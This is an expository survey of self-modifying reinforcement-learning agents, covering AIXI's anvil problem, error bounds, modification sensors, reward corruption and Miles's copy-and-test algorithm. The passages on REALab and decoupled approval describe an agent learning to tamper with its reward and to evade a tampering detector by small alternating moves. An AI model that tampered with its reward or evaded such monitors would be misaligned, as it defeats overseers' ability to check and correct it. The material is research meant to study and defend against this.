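*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposed that the agent learn the value of its actions from its own record. For each past step, the agent adds up the discounted utility it has received since then and scales the sum as if that sequence of utilities repeated forever. With γ = 0.9, utilities of 1, 0 and 1 add up to 1.81. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ gives about 6.7, out of a maximum of 10. The agent treats these values as further observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record. It then uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action.

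Since the agent doesn't simulate its future decisions, it doesn't need to assume anything about what it will become. Hibbard's example is chess, where a program's rating rises roughly predictably with the number of moves it searches ahead. An agent that learned this relationship could estimate the benefit of a faster processor before installing it. It could also learn from watching other agents change, since a short program that accounts for both their improvements and its own is likely to fit the record best.

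Such a prediction is only as accurate as the agent's generalisation from past cases. Hibbard doubted anyone could prove that the agent would never corrupt the people who supply its rewards, and suggested that safety may have to depend on statistical confidence.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires the first policy to be exactly optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when it is only nearly so. They kept the rest of the model, including the agent's power to install any policy at any time. Their agent is an "ε-optimizer": the total discounted utility it can expect at the start is at most ε below the best possible. (This ε is a margin of error and has nothing to do with the exploration rate.)

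They proved that by step t, self-modification can cost the agent an expected future utility of up to

min( ε / γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ) ).

The second term is the most that any agent can lose. The first term follows from discounting, which reduces a loss of δ that begins at step t to γ^{t−1} × δ at the start. The first policy allows this loss if the product is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^{t−1}.

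With γ = 0.9 the maximum total utility is 10. An initial error of 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, then allows these losses:

| Step | Largest expected loss of future utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can come close to this bound. In their example, a good action earns 1 and a bad action earns 0. The agent installs a series of policies that choose the good action for a while and the bad one forever after. With the figures above, it can choose the good action for 44 steps and earn nothing from step 45 on. Discounted to the start, the lost reward is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

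An agent that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation loses at most ε of its future utility at any step. The self-modifying agent meets that standard only at the start, and it can install successors that don't meet it at all. Less discounting slows the decline. With γ = 0.99 and the same error of 1% of the maximum, the possible loss becomes total at step 460 instead of step 45.

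Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. Their possible losses don't grow with time. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most ε, the bound is

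2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 1.65 with the same numbers. These agents never install a successor that looks worse by their own lights, so an error remains but does not compound.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly. The decline also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. Designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would still want the agent to work at step 45. If the discount factor instead expressed what they really want, they would lose at most 0.1 from a collapse at that step.

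Limited data can also mislead a self-modifying agent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines learners that change their own learning methods based on finite evidence. Such a learner can make its set of possible predictors so flexible that it can no longer tell from its data which ones will do well on new cases. Under the paper's safeguard, the learner accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the flexibility of the new set below a cap.

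### The anvil problem

Unlike these agents, AIXI does not allow for the possibility that an action will change it. It plans by calculating which actions would be best at every future step, and it assumes that the same calculation will choose those actions. The reference entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

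AIXI can represent an end to its observations. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter explain that the missing probability allows for the interaction stopping. AIXI cannot represent a blow that leaves it running with a damaged memory or a different way of choosing actions.

One reply is that the agent doesn't need to, because it can learn from pain. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Rob Bensinger, discusses Hutter's suggestion that a person watch the agent and control its rewards with a button. When the agent starts to lift the anvil, the person lowers its reward. After enough of these warnings, the agent avoids anvils as it would anything else that reduced its reward. Sensors on a robot could also lower its reward whenever something strikes its casing.

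The objection in the dialogue is that the agent has learned about rewards and not about itself. The agent is still certain that damage to its body cannot corrupt its memories. Pain can therefore keep it away only from the dangers its trainers thought of and others that resemble them. The household robot under the dripping tap would get no warning unless someone had also made water on its casing painful.

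Engineers could extend the training by interfering with the agent's hardware in small, reversible ways. If the agent can compare the actions it chose with the ones its body carried out, it can learn that tampering makes the two differ. It might then expect an anvil to make them differ permanently, even though it still regards its choices as coming from outside the world. This works for damage to the link between choice and action, but it is less clear that it would work for damage to the process that chooses, because the agent would need that process to make the comparison.

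### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent theoretical work gives the agent a model of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies it might be following and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. It chooses an action by looking only one step ahead and using the mixture to predict its behaviour after that, which makes it more like Sarsa than Q-learning in this respect.

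Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI, but their argument requires the agent's true policy to be among those it considers. This is hard to arrange because the true policy depends on the mixture that has to contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both solved the problem with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even when the program consults the same device. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead adds a small rate of random exploration to Self-AIXI, which allows nearly optimal long-run behaviour to be proved without the original proof's unjustified assumptions.

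Self-AIXI still keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", a version of AIXI that uses a single model for both and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They found that this can spoil its predictions of the world. In the simplest environment they could define, each observation repeats the agent's last action, but for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. These sequences are ones an adversary would choose, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices could produce one. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add to 1 removes the problem in environments without chance.

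*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a single model of a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings, so what the agent learns about itself can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. For example, if another program is probably a copy of the agent, the agent's own choice is evidence of what that program will do.

An agent of this kind could in principle notice that its actions become erratic after it drinks whisky. But the proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent's own decision rule produces its actions, and after the whisky it mostly doesn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly excludes policies that the agent or the environment modifies. Predicting one's own behaviour is therefore different from predicting how an action will change it.

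### Modifications with unknown effects

The realistic calculation requires knowing which policy an action will install. Everitt and colleagues assumed the agent already has this information and called learning it an important next step. Miles's file-sorting program lacks this knowledge. If the program runs an unfamiliar file, the file might add a better sorting routine, remove every routine or do nothing.

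Uncertainty about what the file does would not by itself prevent the calculation. Suppose the program's future is worth 6 as it is, 8 with the better routine and 0 with no routine. If the file adds the better routine with probability p and otherwise removes every routine, running it has an expected value of 8p, so the program should run it if p is greater than 0.75.

Finding p is difficult. Hibbard's agent would estimate it from earlier files, which helps if the new file resembles them. If it doesn't, the program must guess or run the file, and running it may destroy the program's ability to use the answer.

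## How an agent can tell that an action would modify it

The file-sorting program could test an unfamiliar file by having a copy of itself run it. Since each test takes time, the program first has to identify which actions require one. Running a file might require a test, but moving on to the next file doesn't. Miles's formal model makes this distinction precise.

### The embedded-agent decision process

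Miles called the model a Markov decision process with embedded agents. Each agent in it is a triple of brain, actions and sensors, and the parts of the model work as follows:

- A sensor reads the state, the agents and their latest rewards, and returns a perception such as "wall".
- A brain takes the latest reward, the perceptions and the list of available actions. It returns one action, together with the brain that the agent will use at the next step.
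- The reward function gives each agent a number.
- The transition function returns the next state and the next list of agents, so it can change, add or delete agents.

Since a brain returns its own successor, learning takes place inside the model. A Q-table with one corrected entry is formally a new brain.

Suppose an agent with an exploration rate of 0.05 stands just west of the whisky. One time step then runs in this order:

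1. The sensors report whisky to the east and empty floor in the other directions.
2. The brain corrects the Q-table entry for the previous move and chooses "go east". The corrected table is part of the brain it returns.
3. The reward function gives the agent 0, because it is not at the goal.
4. The transition function moves the agent onto the whisky and sets its exploration rate to 0.9.

The action counts as a modification because the agent was different after the fourth step than before it. The comparison has to start after the brain's own update. Otherwise, ordinary learning would make nearly every step count as a modification, and an agent that tested each modification on a copy would spend most of its time testing.

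Whether an action counts as modifying depends on the state. Going east modifies the agent only if something to the east can change it. The definition also gives odd results when the action doesn't cause the change. In another of Miles's examples, the owner of a house randomly adds and removes robots' parts while the robots clean. If the owner takes off a camera while a robot is sweeping, sweeping counts as a modifying action, although the robot would have lost the camera anyway. A stricter definition would compare each action with waiting.

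Whether an action modifies the agent also depends on what the designer treats as part of the agent. In Langlois and Everitt's version of the whisky environment, once the agent drinks, the environment replaces most of its chosen actions with random ones but doesn't change its exploration rate. The agent moves mostly at random, as in the original, but its brain, actions and sensors are unchanged, so by Miles's definition it has not been modified.

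### Modification sensors and identities

To test modifications on a copy, an agent must know before acting whether an action would modify it, and it must recognise a modification that it has already tested.

For the whisky grid, Miles met the first requirement with four extra sensors, one for each direction. The sensor "is north-state modifying" returns true if a step north would modify the agent. Miles considered the objection that this programs the desired behaviour into the agent, and replied that the agent still has no information about what the whisky does. The reply is fair, since the same sensor would also flag a helpful modification. But the detection is programmed in by whoever wrote the grid and knew which squares modify the agent. Outside a simulator, there may be nobody who knows which actions would do so.

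Second, the agent must be able to identify each modification. Otherwise, it would start a new trial every time it came across the whisky. On the grid, the agent can use its ordinary sensors, which return different perceptions for whisky and soap. In the file-sorting task, a sensor returns "not executable" for an ordinary file and a hash for a program. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, such as 617f6a. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one character almost always produces a different one. The agent can therefore recognise a program it has tested, but it can't tell from the hash what an untested program does.

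A hash identifies a file, not its effect, so correcting a spelling mistake in a program's help text changes the hash and forces the agent to run another trial. The opposite error, treating a modification as the same when its effect has changed, can do more damage. The "java" square, which undoes the effect of whisky, makes no difference to a sober agent. In Miles's pseudocode, an agent tests each modification only once and avoids any it has rejected, so an agent that tested java while sober and saw no benefit would still avoid it after drinking whisky. A better identifier would combine the modification with the agent's condition at the time.

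### Treating everything unfamiliar as a hazard

Miles suggested that an agent without modification sensors could treat every new perception as a potential hazard until tested. The whisky grid has four perceptions (empty space, wall, whisky and goal), so the agent would run four trials instead of one. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps, so the three extra trials would take 3,000 steps, or 15% of a 20,000-step run. The file-sorting task has ten perceptions, three of which are programs that modify the agent, so the agent would run seven extra trials. These would take 7,000 steps, which is less than 2% of a run because Miles used much longer runs for that task.

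These trials take few steps only because the agent tests each perception separately. If it treated each combination of its four neighbouring squares as a new hazard, it could need up to 256 trials. The 255 extra trials would take 255,000 steps, more than twelve times the length of the whole run. A household robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it would need a way to group images before it could use this method.

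The agent would also be unable to move at first, because even empty floor is unfamiliar, and it would have no rewards of its own to compare with the copy's. The method assumes that different things look different. If a patch of floor could erase the Q-table but looked like any other patch, the agent would treat it as safe after a trial on harmless floor.

### Evidence that arrives after the change

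An agent could also check itself for changes by comparing a checksum, which is a hash of its own code, before and after each action. A learning agent has to choose carefully what the checksum covers. If it includes the Q-table, the agent must calculate it after its own update and before the environment responds, or ordinary learning will register as a change. If it leaves out the Q-table, it won't detect the soap's changes to that table. If it also leaves out the settings and covers only the program, it won't detect the whisky's effect on them either. No checksum will detect a jammed gripper, because the jam doesn't change any files.

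The same gap exists for the program that calculates an agent's reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with that program from tampering with the information it receives. A checksum can catch the first kind but not the second, which includes the delusion box.

Checksums also raise false alarms. An edit to code that never runs, which Leike and colleagues give as an example of a benign modification, changes the checksum just as a fatal edit does. The check also comes too late to prevent the modification. If the modification crashes the agent or deletes the checking routine, the agent never makes the comparison.

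The agent could shorten the delay by sending a copy to take the action, letting one time step pass and comparing the copy's code and settings with what the copy's own learning should have produced. It would then need a full trial only if the two differed. This would reduce the delay for an unfamiliar perception from 1,000 steps to a few, but it would miss a modification that takes effect later.

Other signals also come after the action. Leike and colleagues' agent could observe whether it had drunk the whisky, but only because the designers knew which change to report. The one-bit warnings in Gallego's experiments were less specific. When Gallego added false warnings on up to half of all harmless steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still learned to avoid the whisky. This is weak evidence that the warnings helped, since the model had learned to avoid it from reward alone. On another grid, where a forbidden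 shortcut carries a visible penalty only while a supervisor is present, the model's score fell from 41 to 17 when a fifth of harmless steps triggered false warnings.

Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to be worse than false alarms. If an agent can test modifications on a copy, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, but a missed warning means the modification changes the agent itself, not the copy.

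A detector can also learn from examples of earlier modifications. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that stores an agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. The agent's task is to collect apples, but it can also change the reward it reads by pushing the blocks. Experimenters can detect this by comparing the value the simulator wrote with the value the agent read.

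Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained a neural network to detect such tampering from labelled recordings. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not learned to avoid detection. They then trained an agent that lost reward when the detector's output indicated tampering. This agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. A detector that did well on past cases can therefore do much worse once an agent gains by evading it.

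### Feedback from outside the state

An agent with a bucket over its head sees only watered tomatoes. Leike and colleagues asked how the agent could know that the bucket had only changed its view, rather than that it had found a clever way to turn on a sprinkler. The agent can't tell which is true from anything it observes under the bucket.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem with a decision process in which each state has a true reward and an observed reward. A state is corrupt if the two can differ. They proved that without some limit on corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its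 true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a high total in one means a low total in the other.

Their remedy was decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really as good as its sensor indicates. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

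| Kind of feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | The states are worth (0, 1) | The states are worth (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from more than 2q states. With q = 2, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be correct and agree. A single observation from a state known to be safe is also enough.

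In the proof, the agent acts at random until it has seen every combination, which can take a very long time. With 10 states, 4 actions and an expected time of at most 2 steps to get from any state to any other, the formula allows about 2 million steps.

The majority vote works for a bucket that the agent can take off, but it fails for permanent changes to the sensors. Suppose dripping water permanently fogs a robot's lens. Each place then corresponds to two states, one with a clear lens and one with a fogged lens, and all the fogged ones may be corrupt. If q states are corrupt and they make up half of all states, there are only 2q states, so no state can have the more than 2q observers that the vote requires. The robot would need a safe state, such as a workshop where someone inspects its lens.

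*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) presents another approach that needs no outside source. Its algorithm finds corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky", which loosely means that the false rewards stand out from those of nearby states. The algorithm worked in two simple gridworlds. However, a genuine reward can also stand out, as the gold does in a grid where all other steps give a reward of −1.

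Feedback about actions an agent doesn't take can also sometimes remove the need to detect which actions would modify it. Uesato and colleagues had their agent choose two actions independently at each step, one to carry out and one to ask a supervisor about. It learned only from the supervisor's answers.

Suppose the supervisor rates collecting apples at 1 and tampering at −1, and tampering adds 100 to the rating the agent reads. An ordinary agent reads 99 when it tampers and 1 when it collects apples, so it learns to tamper. If the new agent tampers half the time, the extra 100 is added equally often to the ratings it requests for each action. On average it reads 51 for apples and 49 for tampering, so collecting apples still ranks higher.

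In the block simulator, an ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes. One version of the new agent tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent that could not alter its reward. The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts all answers equally. The supervisor in the experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, but a human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen.

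Decoupled feedback mainly addresses false rewards and observations, but the same idea applies to changes to the brain. Before stepping on the soap, an agent could ask someone who has seen what it does. The answer would warn the agent, if such a person exists and the question reaches them.

### The limits of detection

An ideal detector would flag every edit that changes the agent's behavior and ignore the rest, but no program can do this for all possible edits. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no general procedure can determine from the code which ones have it. Behaving exactly like the agent's present program is such a property.

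The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose an ideal detector could always determine whether an edit changes an agent's behaviour. For any program X, an agent that never waits can be edited so that, at time step t, it first runs X from the beginning for t steps. It then waits if X has finished, and otherwise acts as before. The edit changes the agent's behaviour exactly when X eventually finishes. The detector could therefore be used to solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed is impossible.

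Predicting a modification before it happens runs into the same difficulty, because whether a file will ever overwrite the agent's code when it runs is also a property of the file's behavior. Miles's model permits sensors that no computer could implement, such as one that reports whether a program will halt. Defining a modification sensor in the model therefore doesn't show that anyone could build one that works in all cases. Miles proposed limiting the computation available to sensors and brains in future versions of the model.

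The theorem rules out only a detector that always answers and is always right, so useful detectors are still possible. A checksum flags every edit without analysing behaviour. An operating system can deny a file permission to write to the agent's code, so nobody needs to predict whether the file would try. A trial on a copy also avoids the problem, because it tests only whether the modified copy earned more reward in a fixed number of steps.

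The agent can also lose its detector. In the house where the owner swaps parts, each robot has a sensor that reads identity chips on the others' hardware, and Miles notes that the owner may remove this sensor too. Miles's pseudocode treats an action as safe when it receives no report of a modification. If a program handled a missing sensor the same way, every action would look safe. The program should instead treat a missing report as a warning.

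Miles's model also can't directly represent partial damage to a sensor, because each sensor is an indivisible object that the environment can add or remove but not alter. To represent a scratched camera, the transition function has to remove the good camera and add a worse one, which the brain treats as new. The agent can no longer apply what it learned about the old camera's images, even though most of the picture may be the same.

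Rewards reach each agent through a channel outside the environment, so no action can corrupt them. Kumar and colleagues' simulator drops that assumption, and pushing a block in it changes the reward but not the agent's brain, actions or sensors. A sensor built on Miles's definition would therefore not flag the push.

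## Testing a modification on a copy of the agent

An agent can use modification sensors to detect that an action would change it, but not whether the change would help. In Miles's just-copy-it algorithm, the agent tests the change by creating a copy of itself, letting the copy take the action and recording how much reward the copy earns. The agent then deletes the copy, and modifies itself only if the copy earned more reward per step than the agent had.

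The original agent judges the copy by the reward it collects, not by the values in its Q-table. A drunk copy running Q-learning may still have high Q-values even though it reaches the goal less often, which the original can measure by counting how often the copy gets there.

### The algorithm step by step

1. **Ordinary learning.** The agent runs Q-learning, choosing only among safe actions, meaning those that its sensors do not report as modifying. It keeps a running total of its reward and counts its steps.
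2. **Detection.** At each step the agent checks whether any available action would cause a modification it has not yet tested. If so, and if its own record is long enough to compare with, it starts a trial. Until then it avoids the action.
3. **Copying.** The agent creates a copy, which begins by taking the modifying action. The copy then learns by plain Q-learning. It cannot copy itself, and it should avoid all further modifications.
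4. **Waiting.** The original stands still for the waiting period, which is 1,000 steps by default, and adds up the copy's reward.
5. **Comparison.** The original divides each total by the number of steps it covers.
6. **Deletion.** The original deletes the copy, whatever the result.
7. **Adoption or refusal.** If the copy's average was higher, the original takes the modifying action itself. If it was lower or equal, the original avoids that modification from then on.

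The copy may not run trials of its own or make other modifications, so that the original can judge the effect of the modification being tested. If the copy could run trials, it might spend most of the waiting period idle, and the original would attribute the lost reward to the modification. The effects of any other modifications the copy made would be mixed with those of the one being tested.

In the whisky experiments, however, Miles gave the copy only the original movement actions and the sensors for nearby objects. The copy had no modification sensors and used plain Q-learning as its brain, so it had no rule for avoiding modifications. On a grid that also contains the "java" square, a copy testing the whisky could move onto the java and sober up, making the whisky look less harmful than it is.

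### Corrected pseudocode

Miles gives a short outline of the algorithm in the main text and a detailed version in an appendix. The detailed version has several errors:

- It resets both agents' totals and step counts before it compares their averages, so it would divide zero by zero. It also erases the record of which action the copy took, which the original needs in order to adopt the modification.
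- It never adds anything to the original's own total or step count.
- It checks a variable called "timer" that it never defines.
- It works out the next Q-learning action but does not return it.

The short outline has the steps in the right order, and Miles ran the experiments with a Python program, so these errors need not have affected the results. The version below corrects them:

```
waiting_period = 1000
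own_total = own_steps = copy_total = copy_steps = 0
copy_exists = false
tested = approved = empty sets

at each time step:

    if copy_exists and copy_steps < waiting_period:
        copy_total += latest reward of the copy
        copy_steps += 1
        return wait

    if copy_exists:
        if copy_total / copy_steps > own_total / own_steps:
            add trial_modification to approved
        add trial_modification to tested
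        own_total = own_steps = copy_total = copy_steps = 0
        copy_exists = false
        return delete_copy

    own_total += own latest reward
    own_steps += 1
    safe_actions = empty list

    for each ordinary action a:
        m = the modification a would cause, or none
        if m is none:
            add a to safe_actions
        else if m is in approved:
            remove m from approved
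            return a
        else if m is not in tested and own_steps >= waiting_period:
            trial_modification = m
            copy_exists = true
            return create_copy(a)

    return q_learning_step(safe_actions)
```

"Ordinary" actions exclude creating and deleting copies. The copy should run only the last part of the program, where it finds its safe actions and takes a Q-learning step.

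This version also stores the approved modification, whereas the appendix stores the approved action. The difference matters if the surroundings change while the original agent waits. In the file-sorting task, "execute file" might refer to a different file 1,000 steps later, and an agent that had stored only the action would then run a program it had never tested.

### One trial in numbers

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, and then returns to the start. After its first 1,200 steps, it has reached the goal 96 times and is standing just west of the whisky, which it has not yet tested.

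| Step | What the original does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,200 | Learns and collects reward | 96 / 1,200 = 0.08 per step |
| 1,200 | Detects the whisky and creates a copy to the east | The copy drinks |
| 1,201–2,200 | Waits and records the copy's reward | 15 / 1,000 = 0.015 per step |
| 2,201 | Compares 0.015 with 0.08 and deletes the copy | The whisky fails the trial |
| 2,202 onwards | Resumes learning | It never steps onto the whisky |

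The trial occupies the original for about 1,000 steps. At 0.08 per step, it gives up a reward of about 80.

If the square had contained the two-square "legs", the copy might have earned 140, or 0.14 per step. The original would then have taken the legs at step 2,202. The gain of 0.06 per step would have made up for the reward lost to the trial in about 1,300 steps. A modification that raised the average only from 0.08 to 0.082 would need 40,000 steps to make up for that loss, twice the length of Miles's whisky runs.

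The original also discards whatever the copy learned. After adopting the legs, it has to learn to use them, although the copy had just spent 1,000 steps doing so. An agent could avoid this by keeping the successful copy and deleting the original.

### Real and simulated copies

In just-copy-it, the copy acts in the same world as the original. Miles's grid is a computer program, but the copy moves on the same board as the original, and the environment records both positions. The agent has no internal simulator in which to try the action first.

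Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) describes robots with a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs inside the robot alongside its normal controller. The engine contains models of the robot's body and surroundings, and an exact copy of its controller. It simulates the outcome of each action the robot could take next, and can then rule out unsafe actions or recommend better ones.

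In one experiment, a robot had to travel along a corridor among five others that moved about with only simple obstacle avoidance. With the consequence engine, it travelled slightly further, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. The engine required more computation. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), it typically tests 30 actions, simulates 10 seconds of each and repeats the cycle every half second. That is 300 seconds of simulated time every half second, so a simulator that ran one action at a time would have to run 600 times faster than the real world.

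#### Fidelity

A simulated copy experiences only the effects that somebody has built into the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the effects of whisky, the copy will drink it and behave as before. If the simulator includes them, the agent could have looked them up. A real copy can be tested without this information, so it is better suited to a modification with unknown effects.

Even familiar effects are hard to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys how well behaviour learned in simulation carries over to real robots, and concludes that no simulator is perfect. Many simulators treat robots as perfectly rigid and simplify contact between surfaces. They rarely model batteries and typically leave out wear, which changes a robot's body over time. A learning program can also exploit a simulator's mistakes to earn a high reward through behaviour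 that fails in reality.

For a trial, these errors matter only if they change the verdict. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy as the difference between its expected results in simulation and in reality:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Let π be the agent's present policy and π′ the policy it would have after the modification. The simulated benefit, J_sim(π′) − J_sim(π), can differ from the real benefit by at most the sum of the gaps, G(π) + G(π′). The simulation therefore correctly shows whether the modification helps or harms whenever the simulated benefit or loss is larger than this sum. With gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 per step, the agent could trust a simulated improvement from 0.08 to 0.14, but not one from 0.08 to 0.10. However, the agent can measure only G(π) from its own experience, because it has never acted in reality with the modification.

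Prediction can also fail when other agents don't behave as the simulator assumes. Winfield describes two robots with consequence engines that approached each other, each assuming the other would keep going straight. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned the same way at once and had to sidestep each other before passing.

A simulator can still help after a modification. Winfield cites a four-legged robot built by Bongard and colleagues. The robot itself had already been damaged when it used an internal model of its body to work out its new shape and recover.

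#### Cost

A physical copy of a robot is a second robot, which should have the same worn joints and scratched lens as the original, or the trial will compare two different machines. It must also act in real time. A simulated copy needs only computing power once somebody has built the simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once.

Copying a program is much easier, but a full copy must include its working memory as well as its files. If the agent keeps its Q-table in memory, a copy of its files alone would start without it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to save and restore both memory and files for software agents that use language models. Two existing systems took about 840 and 1,072 milliseconds to save an agent's state, and about 644 and 425 milliseconds to restore it. The DeltaBox system saves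 only what has changed since the last save, which reduced the times to about 11 milliseconds for saving and 2 for restoring.

At that speed, almost all of a trial's time is spent watching the copy rather than making it. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) put the delay for a language model call at between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. If a software agent makes one call per step, 1,000 steps take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

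#### Side effects

Deleting a real copy does not undo what it did. If a copied household robot breaks a coffee pot during its trial, the pot stays broken. The copy can also harm the original directly. Miles points out that if the soap could erase other agents' memories too, the original would lose its Q-table while watching the copy. A simulated copy does no damage outside the simulator.

Running the copy in the same surroundings as the original can also change the trial's result. In the file-sorting task, both agents earn reward by putting the same files in order. If the original has just sorted most of them, the copy may earn little at first because few are left to sort.

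Software changes can also be tested on something between a real copy and a simulated one. Wang and Zheng built BranchFS, a file system in which a program can work on a separate branch of a set of files. The branch shares the original files until the program changes one, and the system then makes a private copy of that file and leaves the original intact. If the attempt succeeds, the system applies the changes to the original files. Otherwise, it discards them. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether there were 100 files or 10,000.

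Wang and Zheng suggest trying out a software upgrade in a single branch and abandoning the branch if something breaks, which is close to what just-copy-it does. They also propose an operating-system function that would let a successful branch replace the program that created it, so the agent would keep what its copy had learned. They have not yet implemented this function.

The modified program runs on a branch, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. But BranchFS cannot undo a message sent over the network or a command sent to a device. It also makes the original files read-only while a branch exists, so a user could not save changes to them during a long trial. The copy would work on a fixed set of files, whereas the original must handle new ones as they arrive.

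| | Copy in the same world | Copy on a branch | Copy in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real effects in real surroundings | Real effects on files, without new input from users | Only the effects that the simulator includes |
| Main cost | Real time, and a second body for a robot | Real time | Building the simulator, then computation |
| Side effects | Remain after the copy is gone | File changes disappear, but messages and device commands do not | None outside the simulator |

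Miles's experiments could not show the advantage in fidelity because a second instance of the same grid program would have been a perfect simulator. A copy running in it would have given equally accurate results without side effects.

### The permanent whisky

Miles first tested just-copy-it on a modified version of Leike and colleagues' whisky and gold environment. The new grid is 10 by 10 cells. Each run has between 1 and 10 walls, a start and a goal, all placed at random and fixed for the run's 20,000 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Everything else earns 0, so the whisky no longer brings the 5 points that gave the agent an incentive to take it in the original.

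The main change is that the whisky's effect lasts for the rest of the run, even after the agent returns to the start. Miles made this change because real environments cannot be reset.

An ordinary Q-learning agent, which Miles used for comparison, has almost no chance of staying sober under these rules, because one random move onto the whisky is enough to make it drunk. Suppose it passes next to the whisky once every 10 steps. With an exploration rate of 0.05 and five possible actions (four moves and waiting), it has a 1% chance of randomly moving onto the whisky on each pass. Over the 2,000 passes in a run, the probability that it never drinks is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

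The copying agent did well by comparison. Miles plotted the total reward of every run but gave no averages in the text. Early in each run, the copying agent earned almost no reward because it was standing still and watching its copy.

In one run, the copying agent also drank the whisky. Its drunk copy had by chance earned a higher average reward than the original, so the original adopted the modification. The algorithm cannot correct a false acceptance like this afterwards. Miles attributes such errors to rewards that are rare or vary widely, and notes that a longer waiting period makes them less likely.

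### Java, soap, legs and cameras

Miles then added the java square, which restores the exploration rate to 0.05. This gave the ordinary Q-learning agent a way to recover, and Miles reports that it learned to drink the java and avoid going back to the whisky.

A rise in total reward could have a simpler explanation. A drunk agent moves mostly at random, so it will probably reach the coffee soon. A sober agent mostly follows its usual route, so it is less likely to step onto the whisky. The agent would therefore be sober much of the time even if it had learned nothing about either square. Q-learning's update also gives the coffee no direct credit for lowering the exploration rate.

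The ordinary agent earned little reward with the soap, which erases the whole Q-table. The copying agent learned to avoid the soap permanently, because the soap could erase only the copy's table. The original kept its own table and the result of the trial.

With three modifications on the grid, the copying agent took longer to start earning reward. The pseudocode requires a new record of the original's reward before each trial, so three trials take at least 6,000 steps, or 30% of the run, and the agent stands still for half of that time.

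In other experiments, the copying agent adopted useful changes to its brain (the lower exploration rate), actions (the longer legs) and perception (an extra camera). It also avoided harmful changes to its actions and perception. These results suggest that the agent was not simply refusing every change its sensors flagged, but Miles does not say how many runs were done.

One apparently useful modification, a camera that showed everything within a radius of several cells, consistently failed its trial. Miles explains that the camera made the Q-table too large for the copy to learn within the waiting period.

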